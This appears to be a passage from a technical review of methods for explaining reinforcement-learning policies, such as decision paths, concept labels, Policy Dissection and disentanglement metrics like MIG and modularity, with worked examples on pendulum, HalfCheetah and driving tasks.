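| θ̇ ≤ −0.33 | The rod is turning anticlockwise, at any angle |
| −0.33 < θ̇ ≤ 0.44 | The rod is still or turning slowly, at any angle |
| θ̇ > 0.44 and θ ≤ −1.31 | The rod is low on the left and turning clockwise, from the bottom towards the top |
| θ̇ > 0.44 and −1.31 < θ ≤ 1.44 | The rod is in the upper part of the circle and turning clockwise |
| θ̇ > 0.44 and θ > 1.44 | The rod is low on the right and turning clockwise, towards the bottom |

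"Low" here means roughly horizontal or below, since −1.31 and 1.44 radians are about 75 and 83 degrees from upright. Wang and colleagues interpret the three clockwise paths as separate strategies: swinging clockwise on the left, swinging clockwise on the right, and stabilising a clockwise motion near the top.

The other two paths are harder to call strategies. A rod that balances upright satisfies "still or turning slowly", but so does one that hangs motionless or pauses at the end of a swing. An observer might count two pendulum skills, swinging up and balancing, but no path on this list describes balancing alone.

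The choice of state variables also affects the paths. The trees use the angle itself rather than its sine and cosine, so a rod that swings clockwise through the bottom jumps from the last path in the table to the third. A tree that separates the top of the circle with two thresholds must put the lower left and lower right in different leaves, even if the neuron responds identically in both.

The other three command neurons, 0, 1 and 2, have two, four and four paths respectively. Neuron 0 has a single threshold, at a velocity of 0.33. Neuron 1 divides the angle close to upright, at −0.07 and 0.27. Neuron 2 divides it at −1.27 and 1.66 and has a separate path for velocities above 4.80. Pooling the paths of all four neurons gives 15 *pseudo-ground-truth factors*, which stand in for the known factors that Kim and Mnih had for their drawn scenes. The factors overlap heavily. For example, whenever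 any of neuron 3's three clockwise paths applies, neuron 0's "velocity above 0.33" path does too. The scores computed from the paths include a correction for such overlaps.

One of the 15 paths is labeled only "conflict", which Wang and colleagues use for conditions that contradict each other. Across the six network designs they trained on the pendulum, 13 published paths contain this label. Fitting the trees cannot produce contradictory conditions, because every leaf holds at least a tenth of the recorded steps, and those steps satisfy all of the leaf's conditions. The contradictions must come from later processing, such as rounding the thresholds or simplifying the conditions.

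### From a response back to a path

Finding the current path in a tree requires the world state. A simulator provides it, but a car on a real road may not have a sensor for its exact heading error. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second tree for each neuron, which takes only the neuron's response as input and outputs one of the paths from the first tree. They train it on the same recordings, again with at most three tests in a row, but with leaves as small as 1 per cent of the data.

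Because the input is a single number, the second tree divides the range of responses into at most eight intervals and assigns a path to each. In a HalfCheetah network, for example, a response of −0.914 or lower from one neuron indicates the path that Wang and colleagues associate with a forward flip.

They justify this step by arguing that paths and predicted responses correspond one to one, since each leaf of the first tree predicts its own average. During operation, however, the second tree receives the actual response, which varies within a leaf. Suppose a neuron's responses range from 0.2 to 0.6 on one path and from 0.4 to 0.8 on another. A response of 0.5 could come from either path, and a classifier that receives only this number cannot reliably tell which.

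### Decision-path accuracy and logic conflict

*Decision-path accuracy* measures how often the conditions inferred from a neuron's response are true. At each recorded step, the second tree names a path for each neuron, and the score is

(number of conditions in the named path that the true state satisfies) ÷ (number of conditions in the named path),

averaged over all steps and neurons. Suppose the named path is "velocity above 0.44 and angle above 1.44", and the rod is actually turning at 1.0 with an angle of 0.5. One of the two conditions holds, so the score for that step is 0.5. A path with one false condition therefore still gets partial credit.

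*Cross-neuron logic conflict* measures how often the paths inferred for different neurons contradict each other. Wang and colleagues describe the whole policy at one moment by joining the paths of all neurons with "and". If neuron 0's response indicates "velocity at most 0.33" and neuron 3's indicates "velocity above 0.44", no state can satisfy both.

The table gives accuracy (higher is better), then conflict (lower is better). The first row shows an ordinary fully connected network, the next four show networks with internal memory, and the last shows the NCP. The pendulum and HalfCheetah figures are averages over five training runs.

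| Network | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.53 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.14 |
| GRU | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.49 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.19 |
| LSTM | 0.24 / 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.22 | 0.52 / 0.45 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.15 | 0.55 / 0.38 |
| CfC | 0.25 / 0.16 | 0.48 / 0.16 | 0.55 / 0.23 |
| NCP | 0.47 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.11 | 0.60 / 0.11 |

The best accuracies are 0.47 for the pendulum, 0.59 for HalfCheetah and 0.62 for driving. Even with the best networks, then, on average more than half of the conditions in the inferred explanations would be false for the pendulum, and around four in ten for the other two tasks. These error rates are too high for explaining a single action, such as why a car swerved at a particular moment.

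Some of the pendulum scores are lower than a simple baseline would achieve. The baseline ignores the neuron and always picks the path that takes, at each test, the branch with more of the recorded steps. The first condition of that path holds in at least half of all steps, the second in at least a quarter and the third in at least an eighth, so even a path with three conditions would score at least 0.29 on average. Three of the six networks score about 0.25 or less, which is surprising because the classifier was scored on the same recordings that it learned from. The calculation behind these scores may not match the written definition exactly. The published formula writes every condition as "at most", so a program that followed it literally would count a correct "greater than" condition as false.

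Low accuracy in the second trees affects only explanations that start from a neuron's response. When the world state is available, an engineer can follow the first tree instead, and every condition on the resulting path is true of that state. The pooled factors also come from the first trees, so errors in the second trees do not change them.

A response range can also be a useful warning even if the conditions attached to it are often wrong. Wang and colleagues measured HalfCheetah's reward for forward movement after every step with the forward-flip response. The reward was 7.1 at the next step, compared with 5.4 after all other steps, but three steps later it had dropped to 5.0, compared with 6.7. They explain that a flip first throws the body forward and then leaves it badly positioned to continue. Monitoring one neuron could therefore help detect this kind of failure.

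A logic conflict shows that at least one of the inferred paths is wrong. If every path were correct, the current state would satisfy all of their conditions at once, so the paths could not contradict each other. Wang and colleagues list wrong interpretation as one possible cause of a conflict, but they also suggest that the neurons may have learned incompatible strategies, which this argument seems to rule out.

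Low conflict does not show that the paths are correct. On the pendulum, CfC has the least conflict but one of the lowest accuracies. Wang and colleagues attribute the low conflict to heavily overlapping paths. The published CfC trees for neurons 0 and 1 split the angle at almost the same place, −0.03 and −0.05, so their paths can rarely conflict.

Conflict also depends more on the tree settings than accuracy does. On the pendulum, Wang and colleagues varied the minimum leaf size from 1 to 20 per cent and the pruning strength by a factor of ten. The NCP's accuracy stayed between 0.43 and 0.47, while its conflict score ranged from 0.11 to 0.32.

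### Labelling neurons with combinations of concepts

A decision path can only join conditions with "and". *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) also allows "or" and "not". Its main example is LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. Eight variables describe the spacecraft: its horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its angle and angular velocity, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. The network estimates the future reward of each action, and the spacecraft takes the action with the highest estimate.

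Jiang and colleagues first divide each of the six continuous variables into four intervals. They place the thresholds where the network's estimate of future reward changes most, whereas Wang and colleagues place them where one neuron's response changes most. Vertical velocity, for example, has thresholds at −0.66, −0.48 and 0.07, and the highest interval means the lander is rising. The 24 intervals and the two leg contacts make 26 basic concepts.

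A neuron counts as active when its response is above zero. The label for a neuron is the formula that best matches the states in which it is active. A search starts from the basic concepts, combines them, keeps the ten best formulas and extends those again, up to a maximum length of five. The measure of the match is the *Jaccard similarity*,

J = (states where the neuron is active and the formula is true) ÷ (states where at least one of these holds).

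If a neuron is active in 100 states, a formula is true in 100 states, and both occur together in 90, the similarity is 90/110, or 0.82.

Neuron 19 matches "left leg touching and right leg touching" with a similarity of 0.984. This label is very clear and describes a condition that matters for the task. Neuron 41 has a higher similarity, 0.999, but its formula is much harder to read. It is active when the right leg is off the ground and the lander is either rotating in the negative direction or has a horizontal velocity between −0.34 and 0.48. It is also active whenever the lander is very high or its horizontal velocity exceeds 0.48.

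Jiang and colleagues interpret neuron 41 as a detector of high energy, from either height or speed. That reading is doubtful because the range from −0.34 to 0.48 includes zero, so a lander hovering without sideways motion also satisfies the formula. The formula is probably true for most of the flight, and such a formula easily reaches a high similarity with a neuron that is nearly always active. If the neuron is active in 95 per cent of states, a formula that is true in every state scores 0.95. Jiang and colleagues excluded neurons active in fewer than 5 per cent of states but mention no upper limit.

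A similarity of 0.984 is not directly comparable with a path accuracy of 0.47. Jaccard similarity measures how well a known state predicts whether a neuron is active, while path accuracy measures how well a neuron's response predicts conditions on an unknown state. Jiang and colleagues also reduce each response to active or inactive, which makes matching easier but discards the graded values that Wang and colleagues try to explain.

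To check the labels, Jiang and colleagues changed the state and recorded what happened. Neuron 5 mainly indicates that the lander is to the right of the pad. When they moved the lander from 0.27 on the right to 0.24 on the left, the neuron's response fell from 4.00 to −4.48, and the network switched from the left engine to the main engine. This supports the label but does not establish that neuron 5 caused the switch, because the new position also affected every other neuron in the network.

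Labels of this kind also depend on network size. Wider networks earned similar rewards, but their neurons matched the formulas less closely, which is partly why Jiang and colleagues chose a network with 64 neurons per layer.

### Matching neurons to movements by frequency

Both of these methods start from a neuron and look for a description. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) instead start from a physical quantity, such as a robot's turning rate, and look for the neuron that corresponds to it. They were inspired by primate research in which electrical stimulation of the motor cortex evoked particular movements.

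Policy Dissection runs the trained policy for five episodes and records every neuron and every physical quantity of interest over time. It divides each recording into overlapping windows of 64 steps and calculates how strong each frequency is in each window. The result is a *spectrogram*, written SG. The discrepancy between a neuron z and a quantity s is

Dis(z, s) = ‖SG(z) − SG(s)‖₂,

the square root of the summed squared differences between the two spectrograms. The neuron with the smallest average discrepancy becomes the "motor primitive" for that quantity.

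A spectrogram leaves out the phase of a rhythm, so a neuron can match a movement even if it peaks slightly earlier. Li and colleagues then use the phase to find out in which direction to push the neuron. If p is the average phase difference at the strongest frequency, they calculate

ρ = 1 − |2p|/π.

This equals 1 if the neuron and the quantity rise and fall together, 0 if they are a quarter of a cycle apart, and −1 if one rises while the other falls. To increase the quantity, they replace the neuron's output with the constant cρ, and to decrease it they use −cρ. They usually find a suitable strength c by trial and error.

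The method matches each quantity to the neuron with the smallest discrepancy, even when the match is poor. Rhythmic movement could also make the matches ambiguous. In a steady gait, the knee angle and body pitch both repeat with the stride, so similar frequencies do not show which one a neuron follows. Changing the neurons and observing the robot therefore provides more convincing evidence.

Li and colleagues tested this in simulation by training a driving policy on maps with about two other cars, then running it on unfamiliar maps with about six cars and obstacles on the road. On its own, the policy reached the destination in 75 per cent of the test runs. When people could press keys that set the matched neurons to make the car brake or change lanes, it succeeded in 95 per cent, and the average collision cost fell from 3.37 to 0.05. The result shows that the neurons worked as controls, but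 much of the improvement probably came from people's judgement about when to act, since the success rate was 92 per cent when they took over the steering and throttle by hand.

Li and colleagues ran a test without human judgement on ANYmal, a simulated four-legged robot whose policy already accepted a turning command. An automatic feedback controller made the robot follow a target heading, either through that command or by directly controlling the neuron matched to turning. The precision was comparable, although the robot responded slightly more slowly when controlled through the neuron.

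More complex movements needed more adjustment. To make Cassie, a two-legged robot trained only to move forward, do a backflip, Li and colleagues activated the neurons for height, pitch and knee force together and chose by hand when to stop. To stop a four-legged robot, they added a pitch correction, because hard braking could tip it over. In such movements, changing one quantity disturbs another through the body's mechanics, even if separate neurons control them. All the tested policies took lists of measurements as input, not camera images.

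### Replacing the policy with a tree

In all three methods, the original network still controls the robot. Other researchers use trees or rules as the policy itself. In one method covered by *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each test in the tree checks a feature of the state, and each leaf holds the estimated future reward of every possible action. Wang and colleagues' trees cannot serve as a policy because each one predicts a single neuron's response, not an action.

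A trained network can also be converted into such a policy. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) rewrites a network as a short logic program for KeyDoor, a task with around 10,000 states, and the program performs at least as well as the network. The method calculates the program's expected reward exactly, which requires listing every state the program could reach. This is feasible for KeyDoor but not for a robot with continuous joint angles, at least without a coarse approximation.

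When a program replaces the network, the rules that people read also control the robot, so a mistake in them changes its behaviour and can lower its reward. A wrong label on a neuron does not affect how the robot moves, so it can go unnoticed unless someone tests it separately. However, a successful replacement does not show how the original network was organised, because neurons can have different roles in networks that produce the same behaviour.

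## Three scores for how separate the factors are

Wang and colleagues pool the decision paths of all the neurons under study into a list of pseudo-ground-truth factors and compute three scores from it. *Neuron-response variance* measures how much a neuron's response varies while one of its own paths applies. The *mutual information gap* (MIG) measures how much more information the most informative neuron carries about a path than the second most informative. *Modularity* measures the extent to which each neuron carries information about only one path. MIG and modularity come from research on images, where the experimenter knows the factors and can vary them independently. Decision paths overlap, so they added a correction to both scores, which changes what the scores measure.

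The formulas below use n for the number of neurons, zᵢ for the response of neuron i, Kᵢ for the number of paths in that neuron's tree, and K for the number of paths in the pooled list. Each path Pₖ is a variable that equals 1 at time steps when the world state meets all of the path's conditions, and 0 otherwise.

### Variance within a path

Neuron-response variance is

V = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/Kᵢ) Σₖ Var(zᵢ / Zᵢ while path k of neuron i applies),

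where Zᵢ depends on the range of the neuron's responses and puts all neurons on the same scale. In practice, Wang and colleagues sort the responses into N bins, divide each bin's index by N, and take the variance of the result. Lower values are better. All paths of a neuron count equally, so a path that applies in a tenth of the time steps has as much weight as one that applies in half of them.

A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, which occurs when half its values are 0 and half are 1. A neuron's response spread evenly over that whole range would have a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. Spread evenly over half the range, it would have a variance of 0.021, close to the lowest value for the pendulum under Wang and colleagues' standard tree settings. A good score is therefore possible even when the response varies widely while the supposed strategy stays the same.

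The most similar score in image research is Kim and Mnih's. They hold one factor fixed, such as the colour of the object, and let the others vary. They then divide each number in the code by its overall standard deviation and find the one that varies least. After many repetitions, they match each number to the factor that was most often fixed when that number varied least. The score depends on how reliably these matches identify the fixed factor. Kim and Mnih designed this procedure because an earlier score gave 100 per cent to a network that had learned an object's position and size but ignored its orientation.

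Kim and Mnih compare all the numbers in the code, whereas neuron-response variance is measured only for the neuron whose tree produced the path. The variance therefore can't show that a second neuron does the same thing. It also can't show that a neuron mixes two factors, because the tree can give each combination of their values its own leaf, and the neuron's response may be constant within each leaf.

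Tree size matters too, because a larger tree usually has lower variance within its leaves. When Wang and colleagues reduced the minimum leaf size from 20 to 1 per cent of the data on the pendulum, the variance fell for all six network designs.

### The gap between the best two neurons

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced MIG for networks that compress images into short codes. For known factors v₁ to v_K, it is

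MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_best; vₖ) − I(z_second; vₖ)] / H(vₖ),

where z_best and z_second are the two numbers in the code that carry the most information about factor vₖ, and H(vₖ) is the factor's entropy. A number cannot carry more information about a factor than the factor's entropy, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

For the four coloured objects in the first example, the separated code (c, a) has a gap of the full 1 bit for each factor, so MIG is 1. In the mixed code (c + a, c − a), both numbers carry 0.5 bit about each factor, so the gap and MIG are both 0.

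Chen and colleagues considered averaging only the highest information for each factor, which would have given the mixed code a score of 0.5. They subtract the second-highest value partly to catch this mixing. The subtraction also lowers the score of redundant codes, because if one number already represents a factor reliably, no other number needs to. For the code (c, a, c), which repeats the colour, the gap is 0 for colour and 1 for tilt, so MIG is 0.5.

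MIG misses a different kind of mixing, in which one number encodes several factors. Suppose the code is (2c + a, 0). Its first number takes four values and determines both colour and tilt, while the second never changes. The gap is 1 bit for each factor, so MIG is perfect. *FAVAE* (2019), which applies disentanglement to sequences, describes this problem with a data set of reaching movements. A single number could encode the goal position, the direction of the curve and the degree of curvature, and MIG could still be large. The paper's experiments excluded such cases.

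For this reason, Carbonneau and colleagues classify MIG as a measure of *compactness*, the extent to which only one or a few numbers carry information about each factor. Wang and colleagues write that a neuron correlated with several factors will have a lower MIG than a neuron correlated with one, but this is true only if some other neuron also carries information about those factors.

The gap also ignores every number in the code that ranks below second for a factor. Carbonneau and colleagues built some codes with two copies of each factor and others with four, and MIG was 0.0 for both.

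### Modularity

Modularity reverses the question and asks, for each number in the code, how many factors it carries. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, start from the information m_if that number i carries about factor f. They compare these values with an ideal template t_if, which keeps the largest of them, θᵢ, and sets the others to zero. With N factors, the deviation from the template is

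δᵢ = Σ_f (m_if − t_if)² / (θᵢ² (N − 1)),

and modularity is the average of 1 − δᵢ over all the numbers in the code. The template equals the measured value for the best factor, so only the other factors add to the sum. A number that carries information about a single factor scores 1, and one that carries the same amount about every factor scores 0.

Suppose a number carries 1 bit about colour and 0.5 bit about tilt. If these are the only two factors, its deviation is 0.5² and its score is 0.75. If the list also contains eight factors that the number carries no information about, the sum stays the same but the divisor rises from 1 to 9, and the score becomes 0.97. High scores are therefore easier to reach with a long list of factors. Under Wang and colleagues' standard settings, every published modularity score is above 0.9.

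Ridgeway and Mozer argue that the definition of disentanglement should include modularity but not compactness. Their main example is an angle written as a sine and a cosine, which uses two dimensions for one factor. They add that forcing a network to find the shortest code can make training harder, because few solutions qualify. Carbonneau and colleagues tested a code with four angles, each written as a sine and a cosine, and it scored 1.0 on modularity and 0.0 on MIG. A policy that encodes the phase of a robot's gait in this way could also score high on modularity and low on MIG.

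A code can have high modularity without representing every factor, so Ridgeway and Mozer report a separate score, *explicitness*, which measures how well a simple classifier can recover each factor from the whole code. The closest counterpart in Wang and colleagues' study is decision-path accuracy, but it tests one neuron at a time.

Carbonneau and colleagues found other problems with modularity. When they gradually replaced a perfect code with random noise, the modularity score stayed too high. The formula compares the information a number carries about each factor with the largest of those amounts, so a number that carries almost no information can still score well. The score also fell when they left out some of the true factors, although the code had not changed. Numbers that carried information only about the omitted factors did not carry clearly more information about any one of the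 remaining factors.

### Three families of scores

Carbonneau and colleagues sort disentanglement scores into three families. *Intervention-based* scores, such as Kim and Mnih's, hold a factor fixed and compare the resulting codes. *Information-based* scores, including MIG and modularity, use mutual information. *Predictor-based* scores train a model to predict the factors from the code, then examine which numbers in the code the model relies on.

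Neuron-response variance is closest to the intervention-based family, because it also depends on what stays constant under a fixed condition. But Wang and colleagues select recorded time steps at which the condition holds instead of setting it themselves, so whatever else tends to accompany the condition is present too.

The best-known predictor-based method is *DCI*, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, the three properties that the DUSDi paper reported for its skills. One model per factor learns to predict that factor from the code. For each number j and factor i, the method extracts an importance, then divides the importances of number j by their total, so that the shares pᵢⱼ add up to 1. With M factors, the disentanglement of number j is

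Dⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ pᵢⱼ log_M pᵢⱼ,

which is 1 minus the entropy of the shares, measured with logarithms to base M. If a number is useful for only one of two factors, it scores 1. Equal shares give 0, and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.53. The overall score gives less weight to numbers that matter little for any prediction. Completeness applies the same calculation to the shares of one factor across all the numbers, and informativeness is based on the prediction error.

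Unlike MIG, DCI takes account of every number in the code. Its completeness score was 0.7 when two numbers were copies of a factor and 0.4 when four were. These scores used random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, as predictors. Carbonneau and colleagues consider this version the best all-round choice, although it was the slowest method they tested and needs careful tuning. With a linear predictor, pure noise scored above 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness.

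The choice of score can affect which network looks best. Carbonneau and colleagues trained an image network with 36 different settings on each of two data sets and ranked the resulting networks by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of scores tended to rank the networks in opposite orders. All of these scores require a list of factors, so measuring a robot policy with DCI would still require pseudo-ground-truth factors.

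### Correcting for overlapping paths

In the pendulum example, command neuron 0 has a path for "velocity above 0.33", and command neuron 3 has one for a rod turning clockwise at more than 0.44 in the upper part of the circle. Suppose neuron 0's response depends only on whether the velocity is above 0.33. The response still carries some information about neuron 3's path, because a low velocity rules that path out. The original MIG and modularity would count this as mixing, although neuron 0 responds only to whether the velocity is above its threshold.

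Wang and colleagues correct for such overlaps with *interaction information*, which for three variables is

I(z; P; Q) = I(z; P) − I(z; P given Q).

It is the part of z's information about P that disappears once Q is known. For each neuron j, let Qⱼ be the path in the pooled list about which the neuron carries the most information. The corrected, or *calibrated*, information that neuron j carries about path Pₖ is

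C(j, k) = I(zⱼ; Pₖ) − I(zⱼ; Pₖ; Qⱼ) = I(zⱼ; Pₖ given Qⱼ).

In the example, Q₀ is "velocity above 0.33". Once we know whether this path applies, neuron 0's response adds no information about neuron 3's path, so the calibrated information is zero.

The two calibrated scores are

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_best; Pₖ) − max C(j, k)] / H(Pₖ),

where the maximum is over all neurons other than the best one, and

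modularity = (1/n) Σᵢ [1 − Σₖ C(i, k)² / ((K − 1) I(zᵢ; Qᵢ)²)],

where the inner sum leaves out the neuron's best-matching path Qᵢ. The calibration does not change the information of the best neuron in MIG.

The main text of Wang and colleagues' paper omits the brackets around the two terms of C(j, k) in the MIG formula, so the formula can be read as subtracting both terms. Under that reading, two neurons that respond identically to one two-valued factor would have a gap of −1, which is outside the score's range. The appendix groups the terms as above.

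### The lower bound used in practice

Wang and colleagues do not calculate C(j, k) itself. They state that it requires the distribution of Qⱼ for each value of the neuron's response, which is normally inaccessible, and substitute

L(j, k) = max(0, I(zⱼ; Pₖ) − I(Pₖ; Qⱼ)).

The proof that L is never greater than C takes only a few steps. The information that zⱼ and Qⱼ together carry about Pₖ is the same whichever of the two comes first:

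I(Pₖ; Qⱼ) + I(Pₖ; zⱼ given Qⱼ) = I(Pₖ; zⱼ) + I(Pₖ; Qⱼ given zⱼ).

The second term on the left is C(j, k). Moving the other term to the right gives

C(j, k) = I(zⱼ; Pₖ) − I(Pₖ; Qⱼ) + I(Pₖ; Qⱼ given zⱼ).

Mutual information is never negative, as *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) points out in its explanation of MIG. Conditional mutual information is never negative either, because it is an average of ordinary mutual informations. Dropping the last term therefore cannot increase the right-hand side, so C(j, k) is at least as large as what remains. C(j, k) is also a conditional mutual information, so it is at least 0. This means it is at least the larger of these two values, which is L(j, k).

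MIG subtracts the largest calibrated value among the other neurons. Replacing every value with a smaller or equal one cannot raise the largest, so the reported MIG is at least as high as the exact one. Modularity subtracts squares of the calibrated values. These values are never negative, so smaller values have smaller squares, and the reported modularity is also at least as high as the exact score. These inequalities hold for the true information values, but estimates from a limited number of time steps add further errors.

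The bound also ensures that calibration never lowers a score. L(j, k) cannot exceed the uncorrected information I(zⱼ; Pₖ), because the formula only subtracts from it or replaces a negative result with zero. The exact value C(j, k) can exceed I(zⱼ; Pₖ). For example, if a neuron responds only when two fair coin tosses match, its response alone gives no information about either coin, but together with one coin's result, it determines the other's.

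The exact calculation seems feasible. The recordings contain the neuron's response and the world state at each step, and the world state determines which paths apply. With 20 bins for the response, as Ridgeway and Mozer used, and two paths that each either apply or don't, a program would need to count the steps in each of 80 combinations. The pendulum recordings have up to 10,000 steps.

### Three small networks

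The following example is an original calculation, not one published by Wang and colleagues. Let A and B be two independent parts of the world state, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. A might be which side of upright the rod is on, and B which way it is turning. Each network has two neurons with noise-free responses, and each neuron's tree predicts its response exactly.

**Neuron 1 carries A and neuron 2 carries B.** The pooled list has four paths ("A = 0", "A = 1", "B = 0" and "B = 1"), each with an entropy of 1 bit. For every path, one neuron carries 1 bit and the other carries none, so MIG is 1 with or without calibration.

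**Both neurons carry A.** The list now contains only "A = 0" and "A = 1". Both neurons carry 1 bit about each, so the uncalibrated gap is 0. But each neuron's best-matching path also concerns A, and once A is known, the neuron's response adds no information. The second neuron's calibrated information is therefore 0, and the gap becomes 1.

**Neuron 1 carries the pair (A, B) and neuron 2 carries B.** Neuron 1 responds differently to each of the four combinations, so its tree has four paths, such as "A = 1 and B = 1". Neuron 2 adds "B = 0" and "B = 1", for a total of six. Each of neuron 1's paths applies a quarter of the time and so has an entropy of 0.811 bit, all of which neuron 1 carries. Neuron 2 carries only 0.311 bit, since knowing B leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bit. The uncalibrated gap for each of these four paths is therefore 0.5/0.811, or 0.616. For the two paths about B,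 both neurons carry the full bit, so the gap is 0. The average over all six paths is 4 × 0.616 / 6, or 0.41.

Calibration changes this result to 1. Neuron 2's best match is a path about B, and once B is known, its response adds no information about any path in the list. Neuron 1's best match is also a path about B, because a path that applies half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, more than the 0.811 bit of neuron 1's own paths. The second neuron's calibrated information for the two paths about B is therefore 0, whichever neuron counts as second.

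Calibrated modularity does detect some of the mixing in neuron 1. Given B, neuron 1's response still carries 0.5 bit about each of the four combined paths. The squares of these four values add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the remaining path about B adds nothing. Dividing the sum by (6 − 1) × 1² gives 0.2, so neuron 1 scores 0.8. Neuron 2 scores 1, and the average is 0.9.

| Network | MIG without calibration | Calibrated MIG | Modularity without calibration | Calibrated modularity |
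|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| A and A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (A, B) and B | 0.41 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Neuron-response variance is 0, its best value, in all three networks. The lower bound L gives the same calibrated scores as the exact formula, because each neuron's response determines its best-matching path and the dropped term is zero.

Calibrated MIG therefore cannot distinguish a network that separates A and B from one that represents A twice and B not at all. Chen and colleagues subtracted the second-highest mutual information partly to penalise such repetition, and the calibration removes that penalty here. The CfC pendulum network comes close to this case, because the trees for its neurons 0 and 1 split the angle at almost the same value.

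Calibrated MIG can still be below 1. If both neurons carry the pair (A, B), it is 0.36, because one yes-or-no path cannot account for all the information in a four-valued response, and some repeated information remains after the correction. The score would be the same if the four values were equally common ranges of a single factor, such as speed. The amount by which repetition lowers the score therefore depends on the number of leaves in the trees.

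When a neuron is noisy, the lower bound L can fall below the exact calibrated information. In the network with (A, B) and B, suppose neuron 1 gives its usual response in a quarter of the time steps, chosen at random, and a fixed neutral response in the rest. All of its information falls to a quarter, leaving 0.25 bit about each path for B and 0.203 bit about each combined path. The exact calibrated information about a combined path is 0.125 bit. Because all these values shrink by the same factor, neuron 1's exact modularity is still 0.8. The bound, however, subtracts the full 0.311 bit of overlap between the paths from 0.203 bit. The result is negative, so L is 0, and neuron 1 gets a perfect modularity of 1 even though it still mixes A and B.

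### Factors that come from the neurons being scored

Calibration is only part of the difficulty, because the list of factors comes from the same neurons it is used to judge. In the mixed code, for example, neuron 1 responds with A + B and neuron 2 with A − B. If A and B are the known factors, as in the original image scores, MIG and modularity are both 0.

The mixture scores zero against known factors but looks fairly well separated against pseudo-ground-truth factors, which are the neurons' own paths. Trees that test A and B separately need four leaves to reproduce either neuron's response, so the factors are the four combinations of A and B. Neuron 1 identifies "both 0" and "both 1" perfectly, and neuron 2 identifies the other two. The calibrated MIG is 0.77 (0.62 without calibration), and the calibrated modularity is 0.72.

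The list also omits anything that no neuron represents. In the network where both neurons carry A, no path involves B, so B's absence affects neither MIG nor modularity. For the same reason, a walking policy would not score lower if its neurons carried no information about slipping. A neuron that responds to none of the chosen state variables adds nothing either. Its tree has a single path that always applies, and MIG cannot be calculated for that path because its entropy is zero.

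Scores are also harder to compare between networks, because each network has its own list of factors, and these lists may differ in length and describe different parts of the behaviour. A higher score could mean that a network's neurons are more specialised, or that their trees happened to produce paths that are easier to tell apart.

A good argument for keeping some form of calibration is that a neuron can carry information about two factors either because it mixes them or because the factors are related, as Wang and colleagues point out. An uncalibrated score does not distinguish these cases. Even the network that separates A and B perfectly has an uncalibrated modularity of only 0.67, because "A = 0" and "A = 1" count as two factors and neuron 1 carries information about both. The pendulum's pooled list has many such overlaps, which would lower the neurons' scores without calibration.

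Treating each tree as one factor with several values, instead of several yes-or-no factors, would remove the overlap between paths of the same tree. It would not remove overlap between different trees, such as that between the velocity paths of neurons 0 and 3. Another option is to score the same neurons against a list chosen in advance, such as the side of upright and the direction of rotation. The mixed code would then score 0 again, and a missing factor would be visible if the evaluation also measured explicitness. But someone would have to choose the list, which Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid. The chosen factors may also still be correlated in the recordings, because the policy's actions determine which states the robot visits.

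## How feedback between policy and world affects the measurement

Wang and colleagues compute all of their scores from recordings of the policy at work, so the policy itself helps to choose the states that go into its scores. The mutual information between a neuron's response z and any condition on the world state s depends on

p(s, z) = d(s) · p(z given s),

where d(s) is the share of time steps that the robot spends in state s. In a network without memory, the sensors and weights determine the second term, the response in each state. The first term comes from the whole closed loop, including the robot's body and its surroundings. Kim and Mnih could fix the equivalent of d(s) for their drawn scenes, but nobody fixes it for a robot that runs on its own, so a score reflects both the network's organisation and the places the robot happens to go.

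### One neuron in two cars

Suppose a driving policy has a neuron that encodes only A, the side of the lane centre the car is on (1 for left, 0 for right). Let B be the car's heading relative to the lane (1 for right, 0 for left). The policy steers back towards the centre, so a car on the left usually points right. If A and B agree in 90 per cent of time steps and both sides are equally common, the neuron carries about 0.53 bit of information about B, although heading does not affect its response. In a second car that steers less precisely, where A and B agree only 60 per cent of the time, an identical neuron carries about 0.03 bit.

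The 0.53 bit correctly indicates that someone monitoring the first car through this neuron can guess its heading fairly well. But it would mislead someone who wants to know what the neuron computes, because turning the car without moving it sideways would leave the neuron's response unchanged.

The scores change along with the information. Suppose A and B are the known factors, and one neuron encodes A and another encodes B. If A and B vary independently, MIG and modularity without calibration are both 1. If A and B agree 90 per cent of the time, MIG drops to 0.47 and modularity to 0.72, even though the neurons are the same.

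Wang and colleagues' calibration removes this penalty, but it can also hide real mixing. A neuron that responds differently to each of the four combinations of A and B has a calibrated modularity of 0 if A and B are independent. This rises to 0.78 when they agree 90 per cent of the time, because knowing A then leaves only 0.47 bit of uncertainty about B.

The decision trees can miss the mixing completely. If A and B agree in 90 per cent of the time steps, each of the two combinations in which they differ makes up only 5 per cent, half the minimum for a leaf. The tree for the mixed neuron therefore splits on A or B, but not both. If no other neuron supplies a path for the missing variable, the list of factors omits it, and the mixed neuron gets a calibrated modularity of 1, the maximum. A car that steers well could therefore get a higher modularity score than one that steers badly, even if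 their neurons respond identically in every state.

In the driving tests, each run began at a random position on the track and lasted about ten seconds. Random starts add some variety, but the policy's steering probably determines most of the later positions and headings.

### Scores when factors depend on each other

Such correlations can also shape the network during training, because reinforcement learning uses the states that earlier versions of the policy reached. In the closest large experiment, *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 models on images in which two factors tended to rise together. In Kim and Mnih's scenes, for example, larger objects tended to have larger orientation angles.

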